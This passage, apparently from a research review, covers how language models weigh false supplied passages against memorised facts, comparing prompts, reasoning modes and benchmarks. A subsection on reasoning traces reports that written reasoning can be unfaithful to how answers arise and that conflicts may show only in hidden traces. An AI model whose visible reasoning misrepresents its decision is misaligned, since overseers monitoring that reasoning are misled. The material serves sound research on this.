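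When Sun and colleagues varied the strength of the instruction in their memory-only task, overall accuracy changed but the gap between agreeing and contradicting passages remained. The content of the passage mattered more than the strength of the wording. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from memory, its accuracy was 33.7% with a plausible contradicting passage and 71.8% with an implausible one.

### When the model has already given its own answer

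In everyday use, people often give a model a document after it has already answered. For example, someone asks who directed a film, gets a reply, then pastes in a page that names someone else. Jeripity Venkata used 450 questions and the same kind of one-sentence document to test whether this order matters. In the first condition, the prompt contained only the document and the question. In the second, the prompt also quoted the model's earlier answer ("You said ..."). In the third, that answer appeared as the model's turn in the conversation, and the document came in the user's next message.

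| Model | Document only | Reminder of its answer | Own answer in an earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% |

The figures show how often each model gave the document's answer. Four of the five models followed the document considerably less when their own answer was in the conversation. DeepSeek V3 had the largest drop, though about a quarter of its answers in that condition matched neither source.

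Jeripity Venkata attributes the fall to the model's memory, which an earlier answer activates. The results support this to some extent, because the fall depended on how well known the subject was. GPT-5.5 followed the document on 94.6% of questions about the least-viewed third of subjects on Wikipedia and 71.0% of those about the most-viewed third. The competing explanation, a general tendency for models to stay consistent with what they have written, would affect both groups about equally.

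In the third condition, the user's second message begins with a conflict warning, "New source disagrees", which neither of the other conditions includes. The warning could account for some of the fall, and running the same conversation without those three words would show how much.

The models had answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so many of the answers they kept were wrong.

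A prompt writer who wants the model to follow a document should supply it before the model answers, ideally in a new conversation. Someone who wants the model to resist false documents could instead ask it to work out its own answer first and keep that answer if the passage disagrees, as the Knowledge-Anchor prompt does. This made little difference to o4-mini, whose adoption rate was 84.1%, compared with 82.3% under Baseline. But Lai and Huang tested the prompt only on the newest questions, for which the model seldom had an answer of its own.

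### How often the passage is right

Whether a rule should favour the passage depends partly on how often the passages are correct. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, put this in mathematical form. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention scores zero. Let π be the share of passages that are correct, *S₁* a prompt's average score on correct passages and *S₀* its average score on wrong ones. Its expected score is

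*S*(π) = π*S₁* + (1 − π)*S₀*

which is a straight line in π. A rule that favours the passage has a high *S₁* and a low *S₀*, so its line climbs steeply. A rule that favours memory has a flatter one. Where the lines cross, the better rule changes, and no fixed rule is best for every collection of documents.

The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on FutureBench's newer questions give a rough example. Moving from Baseline to Verify lowered its accuracy on true passages from 71.6% to 56.0% and its adoption of false answers from 71.6% to 60.9%. Ignoring all other outcomes, the two prompts score equally when

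15.6π = 10.7(1 − π), so π ≈ 0.41

Verify is then the better choice only if fewer than about 41% of the passages are true, and few search systems return so few true passages. For GPT-5.1 on the older events, Verify did worse on both true and false passages, so it would be the worse choice whatever share of the passages were true.

Pham Van and Tran also found that merely permitting a model to use its own knowledge does little to make it answer from memory, as with DeepSeek-V3 under Baseline. They selected questions that a model answered correctly by itself and supplied false facts. When the prompt allowed models to use their own knowledge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was right in only 8.2% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 12.0%. Llama was wrong in just 19.9%, so it mostly abstained.

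Their alternative lets the user state the expected share of correct passages. The model first writes notes from its training knowledge, and a small trained network estimates how reliable each note is. Another trained component then weighs the candidate answers using the user's estimate. They tested the system on questions from their own benchmark that they had also used to develop it, where a quarter of the contexts were fully correct. Measured as the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the system scored 45.3 with the Qwen model, against 29.4 for the best existing method.

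The advantage disappeared when the model had little relevant knowledge. On yes/no questions about housing law, the system scored 2.0, while a single ordinary prompt scored 11.4. The system also needs training data and several model calls per question, so it doesn't replace a one-line instruction.

Ying and colleagues' roles illustrate the same point with prompts alone. If the user knew which passages were correct and assigned the child role for those and the expert role for the others, GPT-4's average accuracy on conflicts would rise to 80%, from 66% or 69% (their two tables disagree). Users rarely know whether an individual passage is correct, but they may well know whether a source is reliable. A company could reasonably give priority to its own current price list but not to pages found by a web search.

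## Asking the model to reason before it answers

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. The user can add "think step by step" to almost any question without mentioning the passage or saying which source should take priority. Many newer models don't need this request because their developers trained them to write out reasoning first, either by default or when the user switches on a "thinking" mode.

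This could plausibly push a conflict either way. For the Super Bowl question, the reasoning might begin "The passage says that Bosco performed", which makes "Bosco" the obvious answer. It might instead begin "Lady Gaga performed that year, so the passage looks wrong", which gives the model grounds to reject the passage. Either opening would affect the answer, because the reasoning becomes part of the text that the model continues. If *c* is the passage, *q* the question and *r* a possible piece of reasoning, the probability of an answer *a* is

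P(*a* | *c*, *q*) = Σ P(*r* | *c*, *q*) × P(*a* | *c*, *q*, *r*)

where the sum covers all the reasoning that the model could write. The effect therefore depends on which kind of reasoning the model tends to write and on how closely its answer follows that reasoning.

Reasoning can help a model notice a conflict between a passage and its memory, as it did for GPT-3.5 Turbo in experiments by Wang and colleagues. But a model that notices the conflict may still answer from either source, and o4-mini repeated more planted answers under FutureBench's step-by-step prompt than under its Baseline prompt. The few direct comparisons suggest that free reasoning makes models rely somewhat more on memory, though none isolates the effect of the reasoning.

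### FaithEval asks for the answer first

In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) compared prompts with and without chain-of-thought on a benchmark of about 4,900 questions across three tasks.

| Task | Questions | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 2,400 | The passage gives commuting figures for Dallas in 2015, but the question is about 2009. | "unknown" |
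| Inconsistent | 1,500 | One document names the tiger in *Life of Pi* Richard Parker, and another names it William Shakespeare. | "conflict" |
| Counterfactual | 1,000 | The passage says that wood is magnetic, and the question asks why a branch floats. | Wood is magnetic |

Chain-of-thought prompting improved accuracy on the unanswerable and inconsistent tasks across several model families, but the best model still reached only 71.8% on the unanswerable task. The main text reports no such comparison for the counterfactual task.

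That omission matters because only the counterfactual task deliberately uses passages that contradict well-known facts. In the inconsistent task, two documents contradict each other, and a model can detect this without any prior knowledge of the book. The unanswerable task is closer to the counterfactual one, since a model may answer from memory when the passage lacks the answer, but the passage doesn't contradict that memory.

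GPT-4o also had plenty of room for improvement on the counterfactual task. It answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage. When given a passage supporting a false answer and told to use only that passage, it gave that answer only 47.5% of the time. People scored 95% on a sample of the task.

Another problem with using these results as evidence about reasoning is that the chain-of-thought prompt told the model to "first provide a brief answer" and *then* explain its reasoning step by step. A model that obeyed wrote its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't have influenced the answer.

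Something else must explain the improvement, at least where models followed the requested order. A model may give a different brief answer when the prompt also asks for an explanation after it. The scoring may also have helped, because Ming and colleagues counted a response as correct if it mentioned the expected answer. A model could name a group of Dallas commuters, then explain that the figures for 2009 are unknown, and still get credit for abstaining.

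The published comparison also omits ordinary passages, which matter because a prompt can make a model report problems too readily. Just adding an instruction to answer "conflict" when sources disagree lowered average accuracy on ordinary passages from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o. Asking for reasoning might have a similar effect.

### Weighing the passage against memory

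*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) offers a more relevant comparison. It paired each question with one true passage and one false passage, and counted an answer as correct only if it was true. A model given a false passage therefore had to reject it to answer correctly.

The plain prompt supplied the passage and told the model to use it. A second prompt warned that the passage might be wrong, told the model to use its own judgment, and put the question before the passage. Under both prompts, the model wrote only an answer.

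The third method added written reasoning. The model first answered two separate prompts, one from memory and one from the passage. It then wrote out how confident it was in its answer from memory, checked the passage against the facts behind that answer, and chose between the two answers. The figures below are averages over the six question sets.

| Model | Method | Correct with true passages | Correct with false passages | Overall |
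|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Plain | 93.3% | 10.1% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Warning, answer only | 91.6% | 46.2% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | Written reasoning | 87.1% | 51.9% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Plain | 91.8% | 10.2% | 51.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Warning, answer only | 86.4% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Written reasoning | 79.5% | 27.5% | 53.5% |

The method with written reasoning raised GPT-4o mini's overall accuracy by 17.8 points over the plain prompt. Without written reasoning, it still raised accuracy by 17.2 points, so nearly all of the gain came from the warning, the appeal to the model's own judgment and the changed order.

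The last step still shifted both models away from the passage. GPT-4o mini gained accuracy on false passages by rejecting more of them, but lost almost as much on true ones. The trade was clearly bad for Llama-3-8B, which lost about 7 points on true passages and gained 2.5 on false ones. Llama did better, at 58.7% accuracy overall, with a simple rule that used the model's own answer if the model gave it a high enough probability, and the passage's answer otherwise.

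The averages combine question sets with very different results. On TriviaQA, a set of fairly easy trivia questions, written reasoning raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy with false passages from 48.0% to 71.3%. On ClashEval, where the model had only 20.0% of the answers in memory, the same change lowered accuracy from 25.3% to 17.0%. Reasoning that draws on memory is presumably more useful when the right answer is there.

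This still doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because only the third method showed the model its own earlier answer. Jeripity Venkata found that most models follow a document less when their own answer is already in the conversation, and that could have happened here too. Measuring what the written reasoning added would require giving the answer-only method the same two candidate answers.

One of Llama-3-8B's responses also shows that a model can recall the right fact and still follow a false passage. The question was which city Richard Daley led as mayor for 21 years, and the false passage said Philadelphia. The model wrote that Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, which is 21 years. It then wrote that it had no information about him as mayor elsewhere, treated the passage's specific details as a sign of reliability, and answered Philadelphia.

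### Switching thinking on and off

Some newer models can answer with or without thinking, so researchers can compare the two modes using the same weights and prompt. The closest such tests from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to parts of the question, but they don't use passages that contradict the model's memorised answers.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B with thinking on and off to study how models judge sources. In both settings, a source with specious numbers influenced the models about as much as one with a plausible method. Thinking changed how much weight the models gave some sources, but not in a consistent direction across models. If this carries over to conflicts between a passage and a model's memory, extra reasoning won't reliably help models spot a false passage that looks well researched.

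To test whether memory helps models reason about a passage, *MemoReason* (2026) compared their performance on questions about factual material and on matching questions about fictitious material. Models can have useful memories only of the factual material, so if reasoning made them rely more exclusively on the passage, the performance gap should shrink.

OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes out its reasoning, beat OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which doesn't, by 15.0 points on the factual questions and 12.6 points on the fictitious ones. The gap between factual and fictitious scores was therefore 2.4 points larger for the Think model. The two models were also trained differently, so the comparison reflects more than the presence of written reasoning.

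A second test varied how much reasoning one model, GPT-OSS-20B, put into its answers.

| Reasoning effort | Factual | Fictitious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75% | 87.65% | 3.10 points |
| Medium | 94.25% | 89.90% | 4.35 points |
| High | 92.67% | 88.31% | 4.36 points |

Accuracy rose from low to medium reasoning effort and fell slightly at high effort. The changes in the gap were not statistically significant, so the results don't show that more reasoning increases the use of memory. They give some reason to doubt that more reasoning removes memory's influence.

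Thinking can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) found this even when the prompt contained no added information, although thinking corrected more answers than it made wrong. One cause of the new errors was false information that the model recalled or invented while reasoning. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) found that longer reasoning increased the effects of memorisation when tasks departed from familiar patterns. Both results make the second expectation more plausible, but neither study used a passage that contradicted a memorised fact.

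### Models that mention the conflict usually keep their own answer

In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) examined what newer models write when a passage contradicts their memory. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The multiple-choice questions came from FaithEval, ConflictQA (an older conflict dataset), and the health, psychology and economics parts of MMLU-Pro. For the MMLU-Pro questions, a language model wrote an encyclopedia-style article supporting a plausible wrong answer. Luo and colleagues kept a question only if every model answered it correctly in at least four of five attempts without a passage.

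Each prompt then gave the false passage and asked for a justification of two to four sentences, followed by an answer letter. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the justification explicitly mentioned a tension between the passage's main claim and prior knowledge. It also judged the model's reasoning trace, the text a thinking model writes before its visible response.

Every prompt contained a conflict, but the models flagged it in only about a third of their justifications. They chose the passage's answer more than half the time on every dataset except FaithEval, whose passages contradict very familiar science. On the psychology questions, the models followed the false passage most often and flagged the conflict least often.

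In all five models, responses that flagged the conflict were much more likely to keep the memorised answer. This may be because reasoning brings up the memorised fact and leads the model to reject the passage, but at least three other explanations are possible.

The model may settle on an answer before it writes the explanation. If it is already likely to answer from memory, it has to justify an answer that the passage contradicts, and the natural justification is that the passage is wrong, whereas a model that is likely to follow the passage can just repeat its evidence. Models would then flag the passage as wrong more often when they give the memorised answer, even if writing the justification had no effect on the answer.

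The passage itself may cause both, because an implausible claim is easier to notice and reject. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues embedded false documents in requests such as updating a hospital's emergency protocol, and had the five models rate how plausible each document was. The models flagged nearly all the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The experiment didn't record a choice between two answers, but it shows that flagging depends heavily on the passage.

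How strongly a model has memorized an answer may also matter. Answering correctly four times out of five was enough to pass the filter, so the models had probably memorized some answers much more strongly than others. Stronger memorization could make a model more likely both to mention the conflict and to keep its answer.

Nguyen and Salim avoided a similar problem by changing the instructions. A comparable experiment here would insert a sentence noting the conflict into the model's reasoning in a random half of the runs. If the inserted sentence led to more memorised answers on the same questions, the reasoning would be a cause. Luo and colleagues kept each model's reasoning settings fixed and always asked for a justification under conflict, so their results can't show whether it is.

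### Conflicts that appear only in the reasoning trace

The models, particularly Gemini and Qwen, sometimes flagged a conflict with the memorised answer in their justification but still chose the passage's answer. This suits someone extracting what a document states, because they also get a warning, but it doesn't suit someone who wants the true answer.

Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek flagged the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning traces than in their justifications. A contradiction therefore sometimes appeared in the trace but not in the visible answer, and chat applications often hide the trace. A developer who wants to know about conflicts should ask the model to report them in the visible answer, or store the trace and search it. Claude flagged far more conflicts in its justification than in its trace, so monitoring only the trace would miss many of them.

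A model's written reasoning may not show what produced its answer. *Interpretability and Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought Under Knowledge Conflict* (2026) tested this with 200 questions and eight models. Pieces of reasoning that led to opposite choices, one following the document and the other following memory, were 96% as similar to each other as pieces that led to the same answer.

This suggests that the written reasons often have little to do with the choice, though similarity is a crude measure. Two texts about the same question and document will share most of their words, and a single sentence rejecting the document could account for the different answers. The models' ratings of their own confidence correlated only weakly (0.134) with what the models knew about each item.

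A model can also argue for whichever side it is told is right. Huang and colleagues used this to make training data for Llama-3-8B. They told it that either the passage or its own answer was correct and asked it to explain why. Of the 17,895 explanations meant to support the true answer, 97.9% ended with that answer. They also produced arguments for the false side by telling the model that the false side was correct. A fluent argument for or against a passage is therefore weak evidence that the model would have reached that conclusion on its own.

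An answer can also use information that the reasoning left out. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024) studied cases in which Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly although its reasoning had omitted a necessary statement from the prompt. Its analysis of which statements most influenced the answer indicated that the model had used the missing statement directly from the prompt. So when the reasoning never mentions a passage, the answer may still have come from it rather than from memory.

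### Reasoning confined to the passage

The prompt can let the model reason from what it learned in training as well as the passage, or restrict it to the passage. A restrictive prompt might read "Copy the sentence that answers the question, then give the answer it states, without using anything else you know". This prompt should favour the first expectation, because the copied sentence comes just before the answer. The three main experiments didn't test it.

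| Experiment | Order | Sources the model may use | Comparison without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ming and colleagues | Answer, then reasoning | Only the passage, in the default prompt | Reported for unanswerable and inconsistent passages |
| Huang and colleagues | Reasoning, then answer | Passage and memory | Yes, but without the two candidate answers |
| Luo and colleagues | Reasoning, then answer | No restriction | No |

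The evidence that reasoning makes models rely more on memory therefore comes from prompts that allowed or encouraged them to use memory, and it shouldn't discourage developers from asking models for a supporting quotation before the answer.

A proper test would need four prompts, with and without a request to reason, each with and without the instruction to use only the passage. Otherwise the effect of that instruction could be mistaken for an effect of reasoning. The test would also need harder material than Jeripity Venkata's one-sentence documents, which every model already followed when told to use nothing else. FaithEval's counterfactual passages would be a better choice, provided current models still have as much room to improve on them as GPT-4o did.

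## The prompts on newer models and on other tasks

Researchers still use the narrator wording from 2023, usually in the combined template, which also tells the model to read the passage. In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) used a narrator version as one of three system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) for chatbots about Singapore government policy. They removed the answer from the supplied text, so the chatbot should have abstained. Three other papers report scores with and without the combined template on models newer than Llama-2. The template usually improves scores, by anywhere from almost nothing to over 30 points, but it sometimes makes them worse.

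### Re-tests of the combined template

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a set of conflict questions called ConFiQA. They took facts from Wikidata, had GPT-4 write a passage stating each fact, and made the passage false by entity substitution. They chose facts about popular subjects so that models would remember the true answers.

ConFiQA has three parts, each with 6,000 questions. Questions in the first part are about a single false fact. Those in the second require a chain of two to four facts, one of which is false, and those in the third require a chain in which every fact is false. In one chain, the English footballer Bobby Moore is American and Željko Komšić is the president of the United States. When asked for the head of state of Moore's country, a model that follows the passage answers Komšić, while one that relies on memory answers Charles III.

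The scoring for ConFiQA is stricter than the scoring used in 2023. An output counts as following the passage only if it gives the passage's answer, doesn't deny it, and doesn't mention the memorised one.

The other two papers are *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) and *FaithfulRAG*. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost when the combined template replaced a plain prompt containing the same passage. Bi and colleagues count answers that follow the passage, *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* counts exact matches, and *FaithfulRAG* appears to use a more lenient score.

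| Source | Model | ConFiQA, single fact | ConFiQA, chain, one false | ConFiQA, chain, all false | Natural Questions | SQuAD | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | +15.8 | +6.6 | +11.9 | +27.0 | – | – |
| Bi and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | −3.1 | −6.6 | −8.7 | +26.7 | – | – |
| Bi and colleagues | Mistral-7B v0.2 | +21.0 | +11.3 | +12.6 | +30.5 | – | – |
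| Bi and colleagues | Qwen2-7B | +34.0 | +21.6 | +21.0 | +32.2 | – | – |
| *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* | Llama-3.1-8B | +18.4 | +12.7 | +34.8 | – | +1.7 | −38.0 |
| *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* | Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +4.4 | +10.9 | – | +1.2 | −9.9 |
| *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* | Mistral-7B v0.3 | +21.5 | +31.0 | +31.6 | – | −0.1 | −23.6 |
| *FaithfulRAG* | Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | – | – | +3.9 | +4.8 |
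| *FaithfulRAG* | Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | – | – | +2.2 | +3.6 |
| *FaithfulRAG* | Mistral-7B | – | – | – | – | +2.1 | +0.6 |

*FaithfulRAG* also used RealTime QA and MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions. The template changed the same three models' scores by +7.9, +2.7 and −0.9 points on RealTime QA, and by +2.5, +1.7 and +0.5 points on MuSiQue.

All three papers use the template as a baseline for their own method, so their authors had little reason to tune it. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* also trains its method on part of ConFiQA, an advantage that no prompt had. This should affect the comparison between the template and a plain prompt less than the comparison with the new methods, but a better-tuned narrator might still have gained more over the plain prompt.

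The Llama-2 result on Natural Questions adds no new evidence. Its memorization ratios with both prompts match those from 2023 to the decimal, so the figures probably come from the original paper.

### Where the template failed

On ConFiQA, Llama-3-8B followed the passage less often with the template than without it. For single facts, its passage answers fell from 35.8% to 32.7% and its memorised answers fell from 44.3% to 30.3%, while outputs that fit neither source rose from 19.9% to 37.0%. The memorization ratio excludes those outputs, so it improved, falling from 55.3% to 48.2%, even though the model gave fewer answers from the passage.

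The 3.1-point drop could easily be due to chance. Bi and colleagues report shares of answers on ConFiQA that, for the template, are all multiples of a third of a percent. This suggests that they tested it on 300 questions, which would give a standard error of nearly three points. The plain-prompt scores don't have this pattern and probably come from a larger set. The 8.7-point drop on chains of false facts is less likely to be due to chance.

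Llama-3-8B gained 26.7 points on Natural Questions, where the scoring only required the output to contain the substitute. With the plain prompt, 60.7% of its outputs contained the substitute and 69.5% contained the memorised answer, so at least 30.2% contained both. The template reduced the share containing the memorised answer to 26.0%. Newer chat models write longer outputs that can mention both answers, so the choice of scoring rule matters more for them than it did for text-davinci-003.

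The plain prompts also seem to differ a great deal. With Bi and colleagues' prompt, Llama-3-8B gave the exact expected answer to 0.0% of ConFiQA's single-fact questions. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* reports 60.0% for the same model and dataset, also with no narrator. An exact match would count under the strict scoring rule too, so scoring can't explain why one experiment found 60.0% and the other only 35.8%.

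The prompt is the most likely cause, although the two experiments may also have sampled different questions. The many exact matches suggest that the second prompt asked for a short answer. If it did, asking for brevity may help about as much as adding Bob to the prompt, because a model that has to reply with one name can't hedge by giving two.

Reported results differ most on FaithEval. For Llama-3.1-8B, *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* reports a fall in exact match from 53.1% to 15.1%, while *FaithfulRAG* reports a rise from 63.3% to 68.1%. Wordier answers may explain some of this difference. But exact match rose on ConFiQA with the same template, so the wordiness would have to be specific to FaithEval. That is possible, because some of FaithEval's expected answers are statements such as "Wood is magnetic", which a model can paraphrase more easily than a name. Until someone compares the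 outputs, the FaithEval results are poor evidence for or against the template.

### Whether the narrator beats a simple phrase

In 2023, adding "based on the given text" to the question produced most of the gain without a narrator. Re-tests conflict on whether adding Bob as narrator improves on this attributed prompt. Bi and colleagues found that the combined template beat it for all four models on Natural Questions and all three parts of ConFiQA. In *FaithfulRAG*, the attributed prompt did better in 8 of 12 comparisons, although its average gain over the plain prompt was slightly smaller (2.1 points versus 2.6).

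ConFiQA's chains may favour the combined template because the model has to keep using false facts through several steps. The attributed prompt did little for Llama-2 on those chains, and lowered its score from 38.8% to 33.7% when every fact was false. The combined template raised that score to 50.7%. The chains go somewhat further than the 2023 experiments, which didn't require a model to combine several of Bob's claims.

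A model that follows the passage more often can still misread it. *FaithfulRAG* divides the mistakes models make when a passage conflicts with their memory into answers from memory and misreadings of the passage. On SQuAD, a prompt-based method cut mistakes from memory from 16.4% to 9%, but misreadings rose from 7.1% to 14.1%, leaving the total almost unchanged. On MuSiQue, the method cut the total from 18.8% to 15.4%. Counting only mistakes from memory would make the method look clearly successful on both datasets.

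### Larger models on ConFiQA

The re-tests all use models with seven or eight billion parameters. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* gives ConFiQA scores for larger models, but without the narrator prompt. It also tests them on FiQA, a version with true passages, which helps separate the effect of the conflict from ordinary difficulty with the questions. The table gives the share of outputs that contained the passage's answer.

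| Model | True passages | False passages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.6% | 42.7% | 36.9 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.2% | 36.0% | 36.2 points |
| OpenAI o1 | 89.7% | 57.9% | 31.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.3% | 52.3% | 15.0 points |
| Llama-3-70B | 66.8% | 54.5% | 12.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.4% | 61.0% | 7.4 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.7% | 74.3% | 6.4 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.3% | 58.2% | 1.1 points |

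Within the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model lost more when the passage was false. The larger model may have memorised more of the answers, as on the unfiltered questions in 2023, since these questions were not filtered either.

Reasoning models had some of the smallest and largest losses. DeepSeek R1 lost little, but o1 lost almost as much as GPT-4o. Turning on thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised its score on false passages by only 2.7 points and its score on true ones by 4.5.

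GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had ample room to improve with a better prompt, but both are old models. No published test appears to cover the narrator wording on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, which researchers have used in other conflict experiments, or on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. With simple documents, a plain instruction works so well on newer models that the narrator could add little. It might still matter for harder passages and longer tasks.

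### What one added sentence does

We can also judge how much room is left by measuring how far a false statement changes answers when the prompt doesn't tell the model to follow it. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) does this with questions such as "Which country is Tokyo in?" Contextual entrainment is a model's tendency to give words a higher probability because they appeared in the prompt, even when they are irrelevant.

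Before each question, Liu and Chu put either a true sentence about a different subject, such as "Paris is part of France", or a false one about the same subject, such as "Tokyo is part of France". They scored answers against the truth, so a model that followed the false sentence was marked wrong. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model.

| Model | No added sentence | True sentence, other subject | False sentence, same subject |
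|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 79.2% | 73.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0% | 7.6% | 29.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 80.8% | 74.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4% | 54.4% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 80.8% | 81.4% | 64.6% |

One false sentence reduced the accuracy of base Llama-3.1-8B from 79.4% to 22.4%. This drop can't all be attributed to the model accepting the claim, because an irrelevant true sentence about another place also lowered its accuracy, by 34.7 points. For base Gemma, the irrelevant true sentence lowered accuracy much more than the false one did. Base models often continue a pattern in the text instead of answering the question, and the accuracy score doesn't separate this from adopting a false answer.

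The tuned models are closer to what people use, and the false sentence lowered their accuracy by only 12 to 24 points. Tuned Llama still gave the true answer 55.3% of the time, so an instruction to follow the text could change many of its answers.

Liu and Chu also measured entrainment directly, through the probability of repeating the added sentence. If *c* is a sentence of *n* tokens and *q* is the question, the measure is

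*E* = (1/*n*) Σ [log P(*cᵢ* | *c*, *q*, *c₁* … *cᵢ₋₁*) − log P(*cᵢ* | *q*, *c₁* … *cᵢ₋₁*)]

A positive *E* means that seeing the sentence earlier made the model more likely to write it again. On questions about people's opinions, *E* fell from 3.91 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. The effect was still very large at that size. With natural logarithms, an average increase of 3.35 makes each token about 28 times as probable. For false factual sentences, *E* rose slightly with model size.

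This tendency seems to depend on a small share of the network's attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Switching off 2% to 4% of the heads, the same ones for every type of fact, cut *E* from 2.02 to 1.11 on average, while switching off as many random heads barely changed it. Some reliance on a passage may therefore be copying that happens whether or not the prompt asks for it. Wording can still matter, but a prompt that tells the model to *ignore* a passage would have to overcome this copying.

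### The same contradiction in different tasks

A question such as which country Tokyo is in takes one step and one source to answer. Sun and colleagues built five tasks from one set of contradictions to test what happens when the task changes but the knowledge stays the same.

| Task | What the prompt supplies | What the model should give |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | One passage | A sentence copied from the passage |
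| Passage only | One passage | The answer that the passage supports, which may need inference |
| Memory only | One passage, as a distraction | The answer that the model has memorised |
| Passage and memory | One contradicting passage | Both answers, with the contradiction explained |
| Two passages | One agreeing and one contradicting passage | Both answers, with the contradiction explained |

For the first three tasks, the passage could agree with the model's memory, contradict it plausibly, or contradict it implausibly. Suppose a model answers from memory that boulders thrown up by an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A passage attributing the grooves to Mars's gravity would contradict that answer plausibly, and one attributing them to an alien dance party would contradict it implausibly.

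The plausible passages came from existing datasets of conflicting answers, while GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones by editing the agreeing passages. A difference in results between the two could therefore partly reflect how the passages were written, and not only how absurd their claims were.

Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In the extraction task, the models could find and copy a claim about as well when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. Some did slightly better with absurd passages, perhaps because the relevant sentence stood out.

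In the passage-only task, every model did worse when the passage contradicted its memory. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, scoring about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that agreed with its memory. The models had no such trouble with copying, so the difficulty seems to arise when a model has to draw an inference from a claim it has reason to reject.

A developer who tests a prompt by asking for a name could therefore overestimate how well it will work for summaries or inferences. None of the 2023 templates has a published result on these tasks, so it's unclear whether adding a narrator would narrow the gap. It might be easier for a model to report what Bob thinks about Phobos than to accept the dance party as a premise, but the model would still have to infer the right conclusion.

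The memory-only task shows the opposite failure. False passages lowered accuracy most when they looked reasonable, reducing GPT-5.2's to 33.7%. Lai and Huang's Adversarial-Aware prompt is meant for this case and tells the model not to trust a passage just because it "sounds authoritative".

Plausibility had no comparable effect in the passage-only task, where models showed no strong preference for the more plausible contradictions, so a convincing passage does not always get more weight. In the two-passage task, all six models did better when the contradicting passage was implausible. GPT-5.2 scored 66.6 with an implausible contradiction and 59.7 with a plausible one, on an F1 measure that rewards giving both answers.

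OLMo2-13B, a much smaller open model, scored almost the same, at 65.8 and 60.9. These scores don't show that it handles conflicts equally well, because Sun and colleagues built a separate test set for each model from the beliefs it held consistently, and GPT-5.2's set was the largest. Comparing one model's scores across passages is more informative than comparing scores across models.

### Repeating the passage or explaining the contradiction

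If a model resists a passage, a prompt writer might add reasons to believe it. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding a rationale to the plausible contradictions that explained why the passage's answer differed from the memorised one. Because the rationale made the prompt longer, they also made a control prompt that repeated the original passage until it was about as long as the one with the rationale.

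Rationales helped in the passage-only task, but repeating the passage helped about as much or more, even though it added no evidence and took no work. Someone who wants a model to follow a document can therefore try including it twice first, and write an argument in its favour only if that fails. This makes the prompt longer, which could matter with a long report.

In the memory-only task, rationales made the model more likely to abandon its correct answer. The paper is less clear about repetition: its abstract lists it among the strategies that harm tasks requiring memory, but its detailed results describe the models as not overly distracted by the repeated text. Rationales are therefore the clearer risk when a model should answer from memory, and repetition needs to be tested on the task in question.

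Repetition also hurts performance when the answer should include both sides. The table groups errors in the two-passage task by what the model answered, averaged across models.

| Contradicting passage | Only the memorised answer | Only the contradicting answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown once | 37.4% | 23.1% | 39.4% |
| Repeated | 14.6% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Shown with a rationale | 35.7% | 23.2% | 41.1% |

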